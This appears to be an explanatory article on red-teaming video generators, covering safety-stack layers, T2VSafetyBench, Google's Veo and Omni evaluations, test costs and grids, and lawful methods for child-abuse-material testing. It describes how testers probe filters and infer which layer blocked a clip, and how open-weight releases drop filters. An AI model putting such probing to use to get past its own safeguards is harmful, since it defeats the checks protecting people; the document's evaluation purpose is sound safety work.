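# Adversarial Testing of Video Generation Models: What Changes from Testing Chatbots

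## How a video generator is built, and how testing it departs from testing a chatbot

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system break its safety rules, to find and fix weaknesses. The term comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy, and computer-security specialists used it before AI developers did. Chatbot developers now routinely red-team their models before release, and so do developers of video generators, which make video, often with sound, from text, images, audio or other video. Google used both specialist internal teams and recruited participants to red-team its 2025 model Veo 3, according to the model's technical report, *Veo*.

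A chatbot is fairly simple to test. The tester types text and gets text back. The developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, so a refusal comes from the same network that would have written the answer. Many chatbots also have filters around them, but much of the refusing comes from this training. To score an answer, the tester passes it to an automated judge, a second model that checks whether the answer breaks a rule. Each attempt costs a fraction of a cent, so a tester can try thousands of wordings and report an attack success rate, the share of test prompts that yield a harmful output.

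### One request, followed through the system

When a user of a commercial video service enters a prompt and attaches a photograph, the video model is only one of several programs that handle the request before a clip comes back. The safeguards around the model make up its safety stack. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes one such stack layer by layer, for a product that OpenAI has since closed, and Google's documents show a similar design.

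An input filter checks the request first. In Sora 2, classifiers (models that sort content into permitted and forbidden) checked the prompt and any uploaded image, and the system generated nothing if they flagged a violation. Google runs the same kind of check on the text, images and video that customers send to Veo.

In many systems, a language model called a prompt rewriter then expands or alters the prompt before the video model receives it. Users write short prompts that leave out details the video needs, such as the lighting and the faces in the background. Google's developer documentation for Gemini Omni, its newer family of video models, shows a "thought" step between the user's input and the finished video. Testers therefore can't assume that the video model received the prompt they typed. Filling in missing details can also cause harm when no one is attacking the system. Google gives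 the example of a user who asks for "a video of a civil conflict" and receives extreme gore, when a milder clip would have met the request equally well.

The model then generates the clip, and an output scan checks it. OpenAI checked Sora 2's output with classifiers for child sexual abuse material and with a "safety-focused reasoning monitor", a model it had trained specifically to reason about its content policies. The scan covered the video frames, a transcript of the audio and a written description of the scene. A transcript records speech but little of its tone, and it usually leaves out sound effects, so harm conveyed by tone or sound effects was less likely to reach a classifier.

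A clip that passes also gets provenance marks, which show its origin. OpenAI attached metadata to every Sora 2 file using C2PA, an industry standard for signed records of how a file was made, and put a visible moving watermark on videos downloaded from its site or app. Google embeds SynthID, an invisible watermark that software can detect. These marks help people who later come across a clip recognise it as generated, but they don't prevent harmful clips.

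Finally, the service delivers the clip to one user or publishes it in a feed. OpenAI applied stricter thresholds to Sora's public feed, which was meant to be suitable for teenagers, and backed them with user reports, human review and account penalties. Users could therefore be allowed to keep a clip that was not acceptable for the feed.

When a tester receives no clip, any of several of these layers may have blocked it. Veo's interface makes the source of a block clearer than most do. According to Google Cloud, an error message means that the input triggered a filter, while fewer videos than the customer requested means that the system blocked some of the output. Support codes then sort the blocks into twelve categories, including violence, hate and "celebrity". A tester who asks for four clips and receives three learns that the prompt passed the input filter and that the generator produced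 a clip which only the output scan, the last check, kept from the user. A log that records only "refused" or "not refused" would omit this information.

### Latent diffusion, and where refusals come from

Veo 3 makes its clips by latent diffusion. Fifteen seconds of 720p video at 24 frames a second contains nearly a billion colour values, and working on them directly would take a lot of time and computing power. Engineers therefore train an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. One compresses the video into a much smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and the other rebuilds the video from it. Veo 3 has one autoencoder for picture and another for sound.

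A further network learns to remove noise. In the standard formulation, engineers take the latent z of a training clip and mix it with random noise ε:

z_t = a_t · z + s_t · ε

Here t marks how far the noising has gone. As t rises, a_t shrinks and s_t grows until almost nothing of the clip remains. The network receives z_t, t and an encoding of the clip's caption, and estimates the noise as ε̂. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖². To generate a new clip, the system starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, with the user's prompt in place of the caption, removing a little noise on each pass. After the last pass, the decoders turn the latents into frames and a soundtrack. Veo 3 denoises picture and sound together.

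Two things follow for a tester. The starting noise is random, so the same prompt gives a different clip each time, and one harmless clip is weak evidence that the prompt is harmless. And the whole clip takes shape at once. A chatbot writes word by word, which lets a filter cut it off halfway through a bad answer, but a half-denoised video is mostly blur, and the output scan usually has to wait for the end. (Streaming generators, which make a clip piece by piece, are an exception.)

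A video generator's denoising network cannot refuse a request the way a chatbot can, by writing "I can't help with that." Whatever the prompt, it can only return latents, which the decoder turns into a clip. Developers can limit what the network is able to draw, and Google removed unsafe captions from Veo's training data and filtered the training videos for safety. But it also developed Veo to follow the user's request as closely as possible, reasoning that a model that refused everything would break no rules but help no one. The post-training mitigations it names are SynthID and production filters, which act on the generator's inputs and outputs.

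OpenAI's test design also suggests that the production stack is the main defence. Its staff ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2 to produce clips, then measured how well the stack separated unsafe clips from benign ones. The label "helpful-only" suggests that the released version of the generator had some restraint of its own, though the system card has no figure for how much.

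Some newer video generators may also be able to write text, so they could in principle decline a request in words, as a chatbot does. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a transformer that takes in text, images, audio and video and combines Gemini's language abilities with Google's media models; the card does not mention diffusion. TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), a directory entry based on Google's own pages, lists both text and video among the current version's outputs. For most video generators, though, it is safer to assume that a refusal came from the stack.

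### Model, interface and app

If most refusals come from the stack around the generator, a test result describes both the generator and that stack as it was on the day of the test. Tests usually have one of three targets, and the same prompt can produce different results on each.

Testing the bare model means running the generator without its safety stack. This shows what the model can produce and therefore how much the safeguards have to catch. OpenAI tested this way in its helpful-only runs, although its published figures are for the stack. Google tested Veo with its recommended safety filters on, so its findings describe the model and filters together. Such figures are not directly comparable, though readers sometimes compare them.

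When testers use the programming interface (the API, through which other companies' software calls the model), the customer's settings can affect the results. On Veo, Google Cloud blocks depictions of children unless the customer has chosen a particular setting and Google has put the project on an allowlist. Veo also has an allowlist for photorealistic celebrities. OpenAI scanned API and enterprise traffic for child sexual abuse material "unless customers meet strict criteria for removal". Google also varies Omni's filters by region, and at version 1.1 it did not let users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom edit videos they had uploaded. Testers in London and New York could therefore send the same request and get different results without either making a mistake.

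The consumer app adds limits that have little to do with the model. Google launched Omni with a ten-second cap, which it described as a product decision rather than a technical limit, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*. Omni can also change what a person in a video says, but Google DeepMind held that ability back while it studied how to release it safely. Testers who found no way to do this in the app would have been wrong to conclude that the model couldn't do it. Google runs separate safety reviews for the applications that contain its models.

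The same model can also appear in several companies' products. Runway is known for its own video models, but its *Product Updates & Changelog* for autumn 2026 shows it offering ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash and models from Kling. A reseller may add checks or use different settings, so a test result from Runway may not hold for the developer's own app.

Open-weight models are the extreme case. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define the trained network, anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The input filter, output scan and account enforcement normally run on the developer's servers and are not included in the download. If the developer does include a filter or a watermarking step, it is ordinary code that the person running the model can choose not to run. That leaves only what the developer built into the weights, mainly through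 the choice of training data. Open-weight models can now compete with the best on quality. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) put at least one in the top three, as judged by people comparing clips without knowing their source.

Test results also need a date because video generators can change within months. TechInformed reports that OpenAI opened the Sora 2 API on 6 October 2025, added longer clips and video extension on 12 March 2026, and released an editor a week later. Each release added something that earlier tests had not covered. According to TrustList, requests for Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash have gone automatically to version 1.2 since 3 December 2026, so a tester who reruns an old script now tests a different model, even if the script still names the old version.

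### What changes for the tester

| | Chatbot | Video generator |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the harm | Words: instructions, abuse, falsehoods | Pictures, movement and sound, or a combination of them |
| Input routes | Mostly text, often images and files | Text, images, video, audio, set first and last frames, earlier clips |
| Time | The text holds the whole harm | Temporal harm: it lies in a sequence of frames and may be absent from each frame alone |
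| Identity | Statements about a person | A person's likeness: recognisable face, body or voice |
| Realism | Readers know that anyone can invent text | Viewers may take a clip for a recording of a real event |
| Cost per attempt | About half a cent for 500 tokens | About $1.04 for 15 seconds at 720p |
| Judging | A language model reads the answer | The judge needs frames, sound and prompt together |
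| Legal limits | Testers can lawfully make and keep most outputs | Making or keeping some clips is a crime in many countries, even for a test |

TrustList gives prices for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash of $9 per million tokens of text and $12 per million tokens of video. Tokens are the small units in which providers meter a model's output, and a second of 720p video takes 5,792 of them. At those prices, a thousand text answers of 500 tokens would cost about $4.50, and a thousand 15-second clips at 720p about $1,040. Using three-second clips at 360p would reduce the video cost to roughly $70, but a short, blurry clip may hide what the test is looking for. Because each clip starts from random noise, a careful tester also wants several clips for each prompt, which raises the cost. Even without any safety testing, reviewers at the Chinese technology site DoNews report in *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* that they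 spent 100 yuan after trying only a few videos. Video tests therefore tend to use fewer prompts and fewer repeats than chatbot tests, and their percentages carry more uncertainty.

Judging is harder because a caption and a video that are each harmless can be insulting together. In its Veo report, Google gives the example of the caption "image of a pig" paired with an ordinary video of a person from a marginalised group. A judge that checked the text and the video separately would pass both, so Google uses a classifier that assesses them jointly.

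The realism row will go out of date fastest. Google's testers found in 2025 that Veo 3's small errors tended to make its videos clearly fake, and that its deepfakes, though "quite good", were not as good as those from dedicated tools. Google has replaced the model several times since, so it isn't safe to assume that its successors have the same limits.

### The systems that matter in December 2026

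OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and scheduled the API to close on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. A spokesperson cited growing demand for computing power and a turn towards simulation research for robotics, in a statement printed in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Sora 2's system card is still among the more detailed public accounts of a video safety stack. Researchers can still learn from past tests of Sora 2, but they can't repeat them on the product, and the results don't describe anything the public can now use.

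In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI planned to revive Sora. A Chinese account of that reporting, 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), adds that OpenAI was negotiating with a film start-up whose founders include Bill Peebles, the former head of Sora research. The two sides had not agreed on whether the start-up would receive the weights. If it does, it could build a different stack around the same generator, and the 2025 system card would be a poor guide to the new product.

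Google's current model, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, was released on 5 November 2026. It makes clips of 3 to 15 seconds and lets users revise them turn by turn in conversation. The Gemini app required Google's Ultra subscription to use the model, but free users could try some of its features in Flow and Google Vids (Oberoi, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026). ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. It generates up to 30 seconds of video in one pass and accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as reference material (ByteDance Seed, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing*, 2026), so a tester can vary far more than with a text box.

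The Chinese company Kuaishou opened Kling 4.0, which generates 30-second clips, to all users on 15 October. Kling had passed 100 million users in early June, according to one of its managers in *融资密集落地 AI视频大模型竞速商业化* (2026), an industry survey by the Chinese business newspaper 经济参考报. DoNews compared Kling 4.0 and Seedance 2.5 with two other Chinese models, Vidu Q4 Preview and Wan 3.0. The models Runway resells matter to testers as much as its own. xAI, the developer of Grok, also remains in the field. The Information named xAI and Google as rivals that pressed ahead while OpenAI withdrew.

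General-purpose models have also begun to make videos, by writing code or operating other software. *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026), a Chinese business commentary from 深眸财经, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 can write code, gather material, add a voice-over and assemble a finished promotional film, and that GPT-6 Astra can operate 3D software such as Blender. When code draws the pictures, there may be no video model in the process and no scan of the finished frames. The main safeguard is then the language model's refusals, and the methods for testing chatbots apply again.

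## Choosing the harms to test and the inputs to test them through

Before running any prompts, a tester has to decide what counts as a failure. Many of a chatbot's most serious failures are answers that help someone do something harmful, such as break into a computer network. The harm comes when someone acts on the answer, so testers ask how much it would really help. A video can do harm without anyone acting on it. A fake sexual video harms the person shown in it, and a convincing clip of something that never happened harms the people who believe it. In 2023 a fake video showed Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, making crude remarks. In *T2VSafetyBench*, Miao, Zhu and colleagues cite the confusion it caused as a reason to test video generators for misinformation.

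Other clips are harmless until someone describes them falsely. A generated explosion in a city street would be ordinary in a thriller, but it becomes disinformation if someone posts it as last night's news. The tester never sees that caption. A tester who fails every clip that could deceive people under a false caption will fail nearly everything realistic, but one who ignores captions will pass a fake terrorist attack. A workable compromise is to fail realistic clips of attacks, disasters or elections when they show an identifiable place or person, and to pass the rest. Whatever the rule, the tester should write it down before seeing any clips.

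### Deliberate misuse and innocent requests

Google divided Veo's content risks into deliberate misuse and harmful output from innocent requests, and Google DeepMind kept that division for Gemini Omni Flash in May 2026. Misuse covers attempts to commit fraud or to make disinformation, hateful material or sexual imagery of someone who has not consented. The second category covers harmful output that the user didn't ask for. In Google's example, a user asks for a video of a civil conflict and gets gore.

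The safety stack handles that example poorly. The input filter should let the request through, because the rules allow it. The output scan can catch the gore only if the developer bans gore for everyone, including people who want it for a horror film. The fault is that the clip doesn't match the request, so whoever judges the clip has to see the prompt and consider whether the user wanted gore.

Misuse and accidents also need different test prompts. For misuse, testers write hostile prompts and expect a fair number to succeed. Testing for accidents requires ordinary prompts like those real users type, and many of them, because failures should be rare. If one ordinary request in 1,000 returned something harmful, a service with a million requests a day would produce 1,000 harmful clips daily, but a tester would have to generate about 3,000 clips for a 95% chance of seeing even one. At the $1.04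 a clip worked out earlier, that would cost about $3,100. A small test that finds no accidents therefore provides little information about how often they happen.

### T2VSafetyBench, an early list of harms

T2VSafetyBench (2024) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with a fixed way of scoring the results. The models Miao and colleagues tested with it are now old, but its list of harms is still a useful place to start. They drew up the list from the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and from a survey of dozens of AI safety practitioners. They call each type of harm an "aspect" and sort the aspects into four categories.

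| Category | Aspects |
|---|---|
| Content safety | Pornography, borderline pornography, violence, gore, disturbing content |
| Legal and rights-related | Public figures, discrimination, political sensitivity, copyright and trademark |
| Societal | Illegal activities, misinformation and falsehoods |
| Temporal | Sequential action, dynamic variation, coherent context |

Published counts of these aspects differ because the benchmark changed. The 2024 preprint by Miao and colleagues had 12 aspects and 4,400 prompts. For the final version, presented at the NeurIPS conference, they split temporal risk into three aspects, bringing the total to 14, and increased the number of prompts to 5,151.

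The three temporal aspects were new. Sequential action covers movements that are harmful even though each frame is harmless by itself. Dynamic variation covers one thing turning into another, as when a man eating a burger becomes a pig. Coherent context covers elements that become offensive when the viewer links them, such as a billboard that shows half of an obscenity and then the other half. Unlike the other eleven aspects, these three describe where in the clip the harm lies. A harmful sequence can also be sexual, violent or racist, so a tester who copies the list should expect overlaps.

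The largest group of prompts, 1,787, came from VidProM, a collection of 1.67 million prompts by real users. Miao and colleagues kept prompts that a text classifier rated more than 80% likely to be unsafe, then reviewed them by hand. Because a text classifier picks out offensive words, this group probably contains few politely worded prompts that still produce a harmful picture. They wrote another 665 prompts to match unsafe images in an existing dataset, and took 389 from two smaller collections. GPT-4 wrote 1,558 more, and the last 752 came from published methods for attacking image generators.

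GPT-4o scored each clip from one frame per second, the prompt and a definition of the harm. A score above 50% counted as unsafe. Sixty volunteers also watched the full clips, at least three per clip, and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, though less on the temporal aspects. GPT-4o received no sound, and all the prompts were text.

Miao and colleagues kept their main experiment small because of cost and blocking by some of the services. They ran 689 of the prompts on nine models and made one clip for each prompt. For most of the models, the published percentages imply only 27 prompts about public figures and 21 about copyright, so a single clip changes those scores by four or five percentage points.

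The average attack success rate, as judged by the volunteers, ranged from 19% for Open-Sora-Plan to 62% for Open-Sora. Both are open models, and neither had a filter for unsafe content. Miao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to Open-Sora-Plan's limited ability. It often failed to draw a recognisable celebrity or a clear trademark, or missed a sexual hint in the prompt. They concluded from such cases that usability and safety trade off against each other, and that risks would rise as generators improved.

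The first half of that argument is convincing. A model that can't draw a face can't imitate anyone, so its low score doesn't measure its safeguards. The evidence from temporal harm is much weaker. In the preprint, the volunteers judged only 3% of Open-Sora 1.1's temporal clips unsafe, and Miao and colleagues took this as a sign that weak generators can't produce such harm. In the final version, the same release scored 67% on sequential action and 94% on dynamic variation, the highest of all nine models on both. Since the model hadn't changed, the difference must come from the prompts, the sampling or the judging. Kling, a capable commercial model, also had the second-lowest average, at 27%, which suggests that a developer can offset greater ability with better filters.

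Testers can guard against this confusion by recording why a clip was safe. The log should have separate labels for "blocked", "drawn harmlessly" and "tried and failed to draw it". A failed attempt is a reason to repeat the test on the next version of the model.

### What Google tested Veo 3 for in 2025

T2VSafetyBench covers what appears on screen. Google also tested whether Veo 3 could give someone a dangerous capability, which developers more often test for in chatbots. Its testers tried to use the model to make tutorials on basic cybersecurity skills, viral videos that would raise money, and training data for harmful robots. They found little evidence of risk.

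A separate set of tests covered radiological and nuclear material, explosives and missiles. The testers looked at fake footage of attacks that could circulate as real, labelled diagrams of weapons, side-by-side comparisons of explosives, and videos of how radioactive sources are stored. Google concluded that Veo 3 modelled the physics too poorly and drew the equipment too inaccurately to give meaningful help.

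Several of these findings rested on things that Veo 3 did badly in 2025.

| Google's finding on Veo 3 (2025) | Weakness it rested on | What Google has published about Omni (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Little risk from misuse that needs readable text | Poor on-screen text | Perfectly accurate text still "a challenge" in May; text promoted as a strength by November |
| Hard to make realistic coercive videos | Visible errors, frequent cuts, dramatic camera angles | Photorealism and single continuous shots promoted as features |
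| Deepfakes "quite good" but hard to control | Little control over speech | Omni can change what a person says, though Google restricted this at launch |
| Little technical help with weapons | Poor grasp of physics and equipment | Better physics and Gemini's scientific knowledge promoted as features |

The November claims come from Google DeepMind's *Creating your prompts*, a promotional page whose examples include a video that runs through the alphabet with a matching handwritten label for each letter. Oberoi also reports promises of better visual consistency and more natural speech in Omni 1.2 Flash. This evidence shows that the weaknesses behind the 2025 findings have eased, so testers can no longer learn much about Google's current model from those findings. It is advertising rather than a safety test, so it doesn't show that Omni is dangerous.

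The May 2026 card for Omni Flash describes the kinds of safety evaluation Google carried out but has no results for dangerous capabilities or bias. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists later updates to the Omni Flash card on 27 August and the Omni 1.2 Flash card on 5 November. The November card is the best starting point for assessing the current model.

Technical accuracy is the right standard for judging a diagram of a bomb, because someone might build from it, but not for judging fake footage of an attack. Few people watching a shaky clip of a missile strike would notice that the missile flies incorrectly, and better graphics will make such clips more convincing. Google listed public panic among the risks of this footage, but its published conclusion about weapons is about whether the model could give "bad actors" technical help. A tester should score the two risks separately, and ask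 ordinary viewers whether they believe the fake footage.

### Bias, a failure that no single clip shows

Google's largest published test of innocent requests was about bias. Google generated 16 videos for each of 140 professions, 2,240 in all, and sorted the people shown by perceived skin tone, age and gender. It also looked at age and gender together, because earlier image and video models had tended to make women look younger. When the prompt didn't specify race, Veo 3 appeared to skew towards lighter skin, but Google's report doesn't give the size of the skew.

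A single video of a light-skinned doctor breaks no rule. The bias shows only across many clips, so an output scan that checks one clip at a time can't catch it. Sixteen clips are also too few to say much about any one profession. If half the lawyers a model generated were women, a sample of 16 would often include anywhere from six to ten women. The pooled figure for all 140 professions is much more reliable.

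Google's testers also ran smaller, qualitative checks, some of which started from an image. They looked at whether the model portrayed similar scenes differently depending on who was in them, and found that it wrongly associated some terms with particular groups. Unlike a still image, a video can also caricature the way a person moves or gestures.

### The case for permissiveness

T2VSafetyBench's definitions of unsafe content cover much of ordinary cinema. "Violence" covers any physical aggression towards a person, "illegal activities" includes depictions of theft and murder, and "disturbing content" includes horror. A model that scored zero in all three categories couldn't make a crime drama, a war film or most of Shakespeare's tragedies. Miao and colleagues accept that such prompts might "over-correct" and censor legitimate material. They removed the prompts they judged excessive, which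 they say were few.

Video generators are meant to serve film-makers, among others. Google gives cheaper prototyping as one of Veo's main benefits, and a director who wants to try out a battle scene before paying for extras needs the battle to look violent. A general assistant might reasonably refuse a request for graphic killing that came without context, but a film tool that did so would be useless for much of a film-maker's work. Over-refusal, or blocking requests that the rules allow, is therefore also a failure, and testers can measure it only if they include permitted prompts that resemble forbidden ones.

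For *SafeSora*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare pairs of generated videos, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The dataset covers 57,333 videos from four models. With separate judgments, a blank or useless clip can't pass as a good result merely because it is harmless.

The main argument against permissiveness is that people can share a clip without its context. A violent passage in a novel usually still reads as fiction when someone copies it, but someone can pass off thirty seconds of a generated massacre as news. The developer also can't easily check that the person requesting the clip is a film-maker. These are good reasons for caution about real places, real people and current wars, but much weaker reasons to refuse a sword fight between invented characters. A tester who counts both kinds of clip as "violence" will push the developer towards blocking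 the sword fight.

### A worked test grid

A tester can lay these choices out as a grid of harms, input routes and types of user. Suppose that the tester picks ten harms:

- sexual content
- child sexual abuse
- graphic violence
- demeaning a group
- imitating a real person
- invented news events
- fraud
- instructions for weapons or crimes
- copied characters and brands
- stereotyped defaults

The five input routes are text, image, video, audio and editing. The four types of user are an ordinary adult, a teenager, a film-maker and someone intent on misuse. The table shows a small part of the grid, listing what the tester would supply for three of the harms.

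| Harm | Text | Image | Video | Audio | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a real person | The person's name | A photograph of the face | Footage of how they move | A recording of the voice | A real interview with the words changed |
| Invented news event | A description of the event | A photograph of a real street | Real footage to continue | A real news broadcast | Damage added to a real scene |
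| Graphic violence | A description of a battle | A still from a film set | A stunt rehearsal | Sounds of fighting | Injuries added to a harmless scuffle |

Different types of user often send similar prompts that call for different results. A bloody battle can be a pass when the user is the film-maker but a failure when the user is the teenager. Google says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it enforces stricter protections for users under 18, so a tester has to check the same request from both adult and under-18 accounts.

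Ten harms, five routes and four types of user make 200 cells. The law restricts what testers may generate for child sexual abuse, so the 20 cells for that harm need other methods, which leaves 180. With 20 prompts in each cell and five clips for each prompt, the tester would need 18,000 clips to cover one version of one product in one language. At $1.04 each, they would cost about $18,700, and watching them once would take 75 hours. Three reviewers for every clip, the minimum in T2VSafetyBench, would bring that to 225 hours.

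It also leaves out combinations of routes, and users do combine them, for example by submitting a photograph, a voice recording and a written prompt together. Five routes allow 31 combinations, including each route used alone, which would raise the full grid from 200 cells to 1,240. That is too many to fill with a useful number of clips each, so testers have to sample.

Testers can skip the cells for any input the product doesn't accept. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* lists text, images and video as inputs for developers, but not audio, which removes a fifth of the grid for that version. Google DeepMind lists audio as an input for the original Omni Flash, however, so testers can't drop the audio column for the whole family.

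A sensible plan for the remaining cells is to try a few prompts in each of the most serious ones, then spend most of the budget where something fails. Testing some low-priority cells at random also helps, because the tester's idea of what is unlikely may be wrong. Some prompts should stay hidden from the model's developers. Google does this for the tests that inform its release decisions, which a separate team runs on prompts that the developers haven't trained or tuned against. A public benchmark can't offer that protection, since any developer can adjust its filters to the published prompts.

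A grid also contains only the harms that someone thought of. For Veo, Google combined large sets of prepared hostile prompts with open-ended red teaming, partly because the possible harms were "less well understood". Google's content red team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, across text, audio, images, video and AI agents. When a tester in one of these exercises finds a harm that isn't on the grid, they can add a row, which adds 20 cells in this example. The published results should list untested cells so that readers don't assume they are safe.

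## Testing for sexual and child abuse material within the law

When a chatbot fails a test, the result is usually offensive text that the tester can keep, score and show to colleagues. But if a video generator fails a test for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), it has made a clip that is illegal to possess in many countries, and the tester may have committed a crime by asking for it. Testers therefore can't measure an attack success rate for CSAM in the usual way, by prompting the model and scoring what it produces.

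AI-generated abuse videos are increasing fast. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse material and has it taken down, identified 3,443 of them in 2025. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) puts the increase from 2024 at 26,385%, which implies that the IWF identified about 13 that year.

### The law in the United States

In August 2026, a federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, held in *United States v. Anderegg* (2026) that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated abuse images at home if they don't depict a particular child, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*. The ruling ended only the possession charge, so it is not general permission to make such images. The defendant, a Wisconsin man whom prosecutors accuse of making abuse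 images with an image generator, still faces charges of producing and distributing them and of sending some to a child under 16. Gullon-Scott (2026) notes in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive in Britain* that the judge who wrote the opinion also invited the Supreme Court to revisit the precedents behind it.

The ruling is almost no help to a testing team, because its members would be producing the clips on a company's servers rather than at home, and showing them to one another. They also couldn't be sure that a generated face didn't belong to a real child.

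The fact that the children are invented is no defence to the other charges either. In a case reproduced in Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a jury convicted a man of receiving obscene anime images of children. He argued that the children weren't real, but the Eighth Circuit rejected this defence because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscene images of either real or invented children. The Justice Department's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors* takes the same position: "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM".

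Neither case involved safety testing, and neither gives testers an exemption. An American tester should assume that a successful test would be a crime. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), which covers the first Sora model, says that the company's red teaming for child safety complied with "legal restrictions" and followed recommendations from Thorn, a child-protection organisation.

### The British scheme for authorised testers

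British law has no counterpart to the American right to possess such images at home. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that making or possessing the material is illegal whether it shows a real child, uses a real child's likeness or is entirely synthetic. Developers have therefore relied on "indirect and imperfect methods" of testing. In November 2025, the Home Office wrote in the *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* that companies couldn't test for the material without serious legal risk, so they couldn't tell when their safeguards failed.

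Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) is meant to fix this. It allows ministers to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence when they check whether a tool was built to create prohibited material or could be used to do so. The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but a tester has no defence under it until ministers have written the regulations, Parliament has approved them and a minister has authorised that tester. Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations by early December 2026, so developers in Britain should assume that the ordinary criminal law still applies to their tests.

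AISI expects the government to authorise a few organisations as testers. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF. Under the Act, regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees, and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Parliament would not vote on each authorisation. The Home Office wants to be able to change the list of testers quickly.

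The Act permits testing but doesn't require it. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the plan but said testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. She has a point, since a voluntary scheme will mostly attract developers who were already careful. But if every developer had to run its own tests, many more people would be making and handling the material. Requiring developers to submit their models to a few authorised bodies would avoid most of that.

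### Lawful substitutes

A tester without an authorisation can still check parts of the safety stack in four main ways, but each leaves something important untested.

The simplest test is to check how the service matches uploads against known abuse material. Matching software computes a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file and compares it with a list of fingerprints from known abuse images. OpenAI used Thorn's Safer tool for this in Sora, rejecting confirmed matches and reporting them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American body that receives such reports. A tester doesn't need any abuse images for this test. The supplier of the list can add the fingerprints of a few harmless pictures, and the tester can upload those pictures through the app, the API and the editing tools to see whether each route blocks them.

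This test can't show how the service handles new material, and everything a generator makes is new. The British government accepts the same limit in its border checks, where officers' software finds only files already in a police database. To address this limit, OpenAI and Runway both added a classifier that looks for unknown abuse material in uploads. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that, from February 2027, large platforms in Britain will also have to look for unknown abuse material in content that users share publicly, if Parliament approves new rules from the regulator Ofcom.

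Another substitute is to test the age and nudity classifiers separately. The tester runs the age classifier on ordinary pictures of clothed children and adults, and the nudity classifier on lawful sexual images of consenting adults. In OpenAI's evaluation of the first Sora, the filters together stopped 97.59% of about 200 violating samples of nudity and suggestive content.

Neither result shows how the classifiers perform on the forbidden combination. This matters less if the service bans all nudity, because the nudity classifier can then block a clip even when the age classifier is wrong. If the service allows adult nudity, both classifiers have to be right about the same clip. If each caught 98% and their errors were unrelated, together they would catch about 96%. But an age classifier trained on ordinary family photographs may do worse on sexual images, and an unauthorised tester can't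 lawfully test this.

A tester can also check whether the input filter blocks a request before anything is generated. This is lawful only if the generator is disconnected, because otherwise the system will make the clip if the filter fails. Outsiders therefore shouldn't try it on a public product and need the developer to give them access to the filter alone. The output scan doesn't solve the problem, because any clip it blocks has already been made. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) reports that in Runway's tests of a real-time generator, borderline requests sometimes let viewers glimpse prohibited content, such as adult nudity, before the system cut the stream. The check took less than half a second on average, but with child abuse material even that glimpse would mean that the system had made it.

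Lawyers should approve the test prompts as well. Britain already bans the possession of guides to abusing children, and a part of the Act that is not yet in force will extend the ban to guidance on creating abuse images. A log of prompts that got past a filter might count as such guidance. Testers can reduce that risk by recording the type of request and the result but not the wording. They should also test permitted requests, such as a school play or a first-aid film about babies, to measure how often the model wrongly refuses them.

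A filter test can't show whether the generator can make the material, whether the output scan would catch it, or whether an innocent request could produce it by accident. The results of OpenAI's helpful-only tests of Sora 2 have the same gap, with figures for adult sexual content, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism, but none for child abuse material. OpenAI couldn't lawfully have generated such clips for a test, so the missing figure isn't evidence of either good or bad safeguards.

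Only authorised bodies should take the last step, confirming that a clip is illegal. A tester who suspects that a clip shows child abuse should stop and follow a reporting procedure agreed with lawyers before the test began. They shouldn't copy the clip, ask a colleague for a second opinion or send it to another company's automated judge, because any of these could be a further offence. Reports go to NCMEC in the United States and to the police or the IWF in Britain. IWF (2026) describes its centre for assessing and grading such material as the largest in Europe.

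These bodies can establish that a particular clip is illegal, but not how often a product makes such clips, because they don't see the requests that produced nothing. Authorised testing could eventually measure that rate. But AISI warns that checking a model before release can't fully prevent misuse, especially of open-weight models.

### OpenAI's under-18 classifier

OpenAI's 2024 system card for the first Sora describes a test on lawful data in unusual detail. The company had built a classifier to predict whether an image showed someone under 18. It wanted to reject images of realistic children but allow fictitious ones, such as cartoon characters, in non-sexual scenes. It tested the classifier on 4,974 images.

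| Type of image | Images | Flagged as a child | Not flagged | Correct, from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 34 | 97.86% |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 1,334 | 97.37% |
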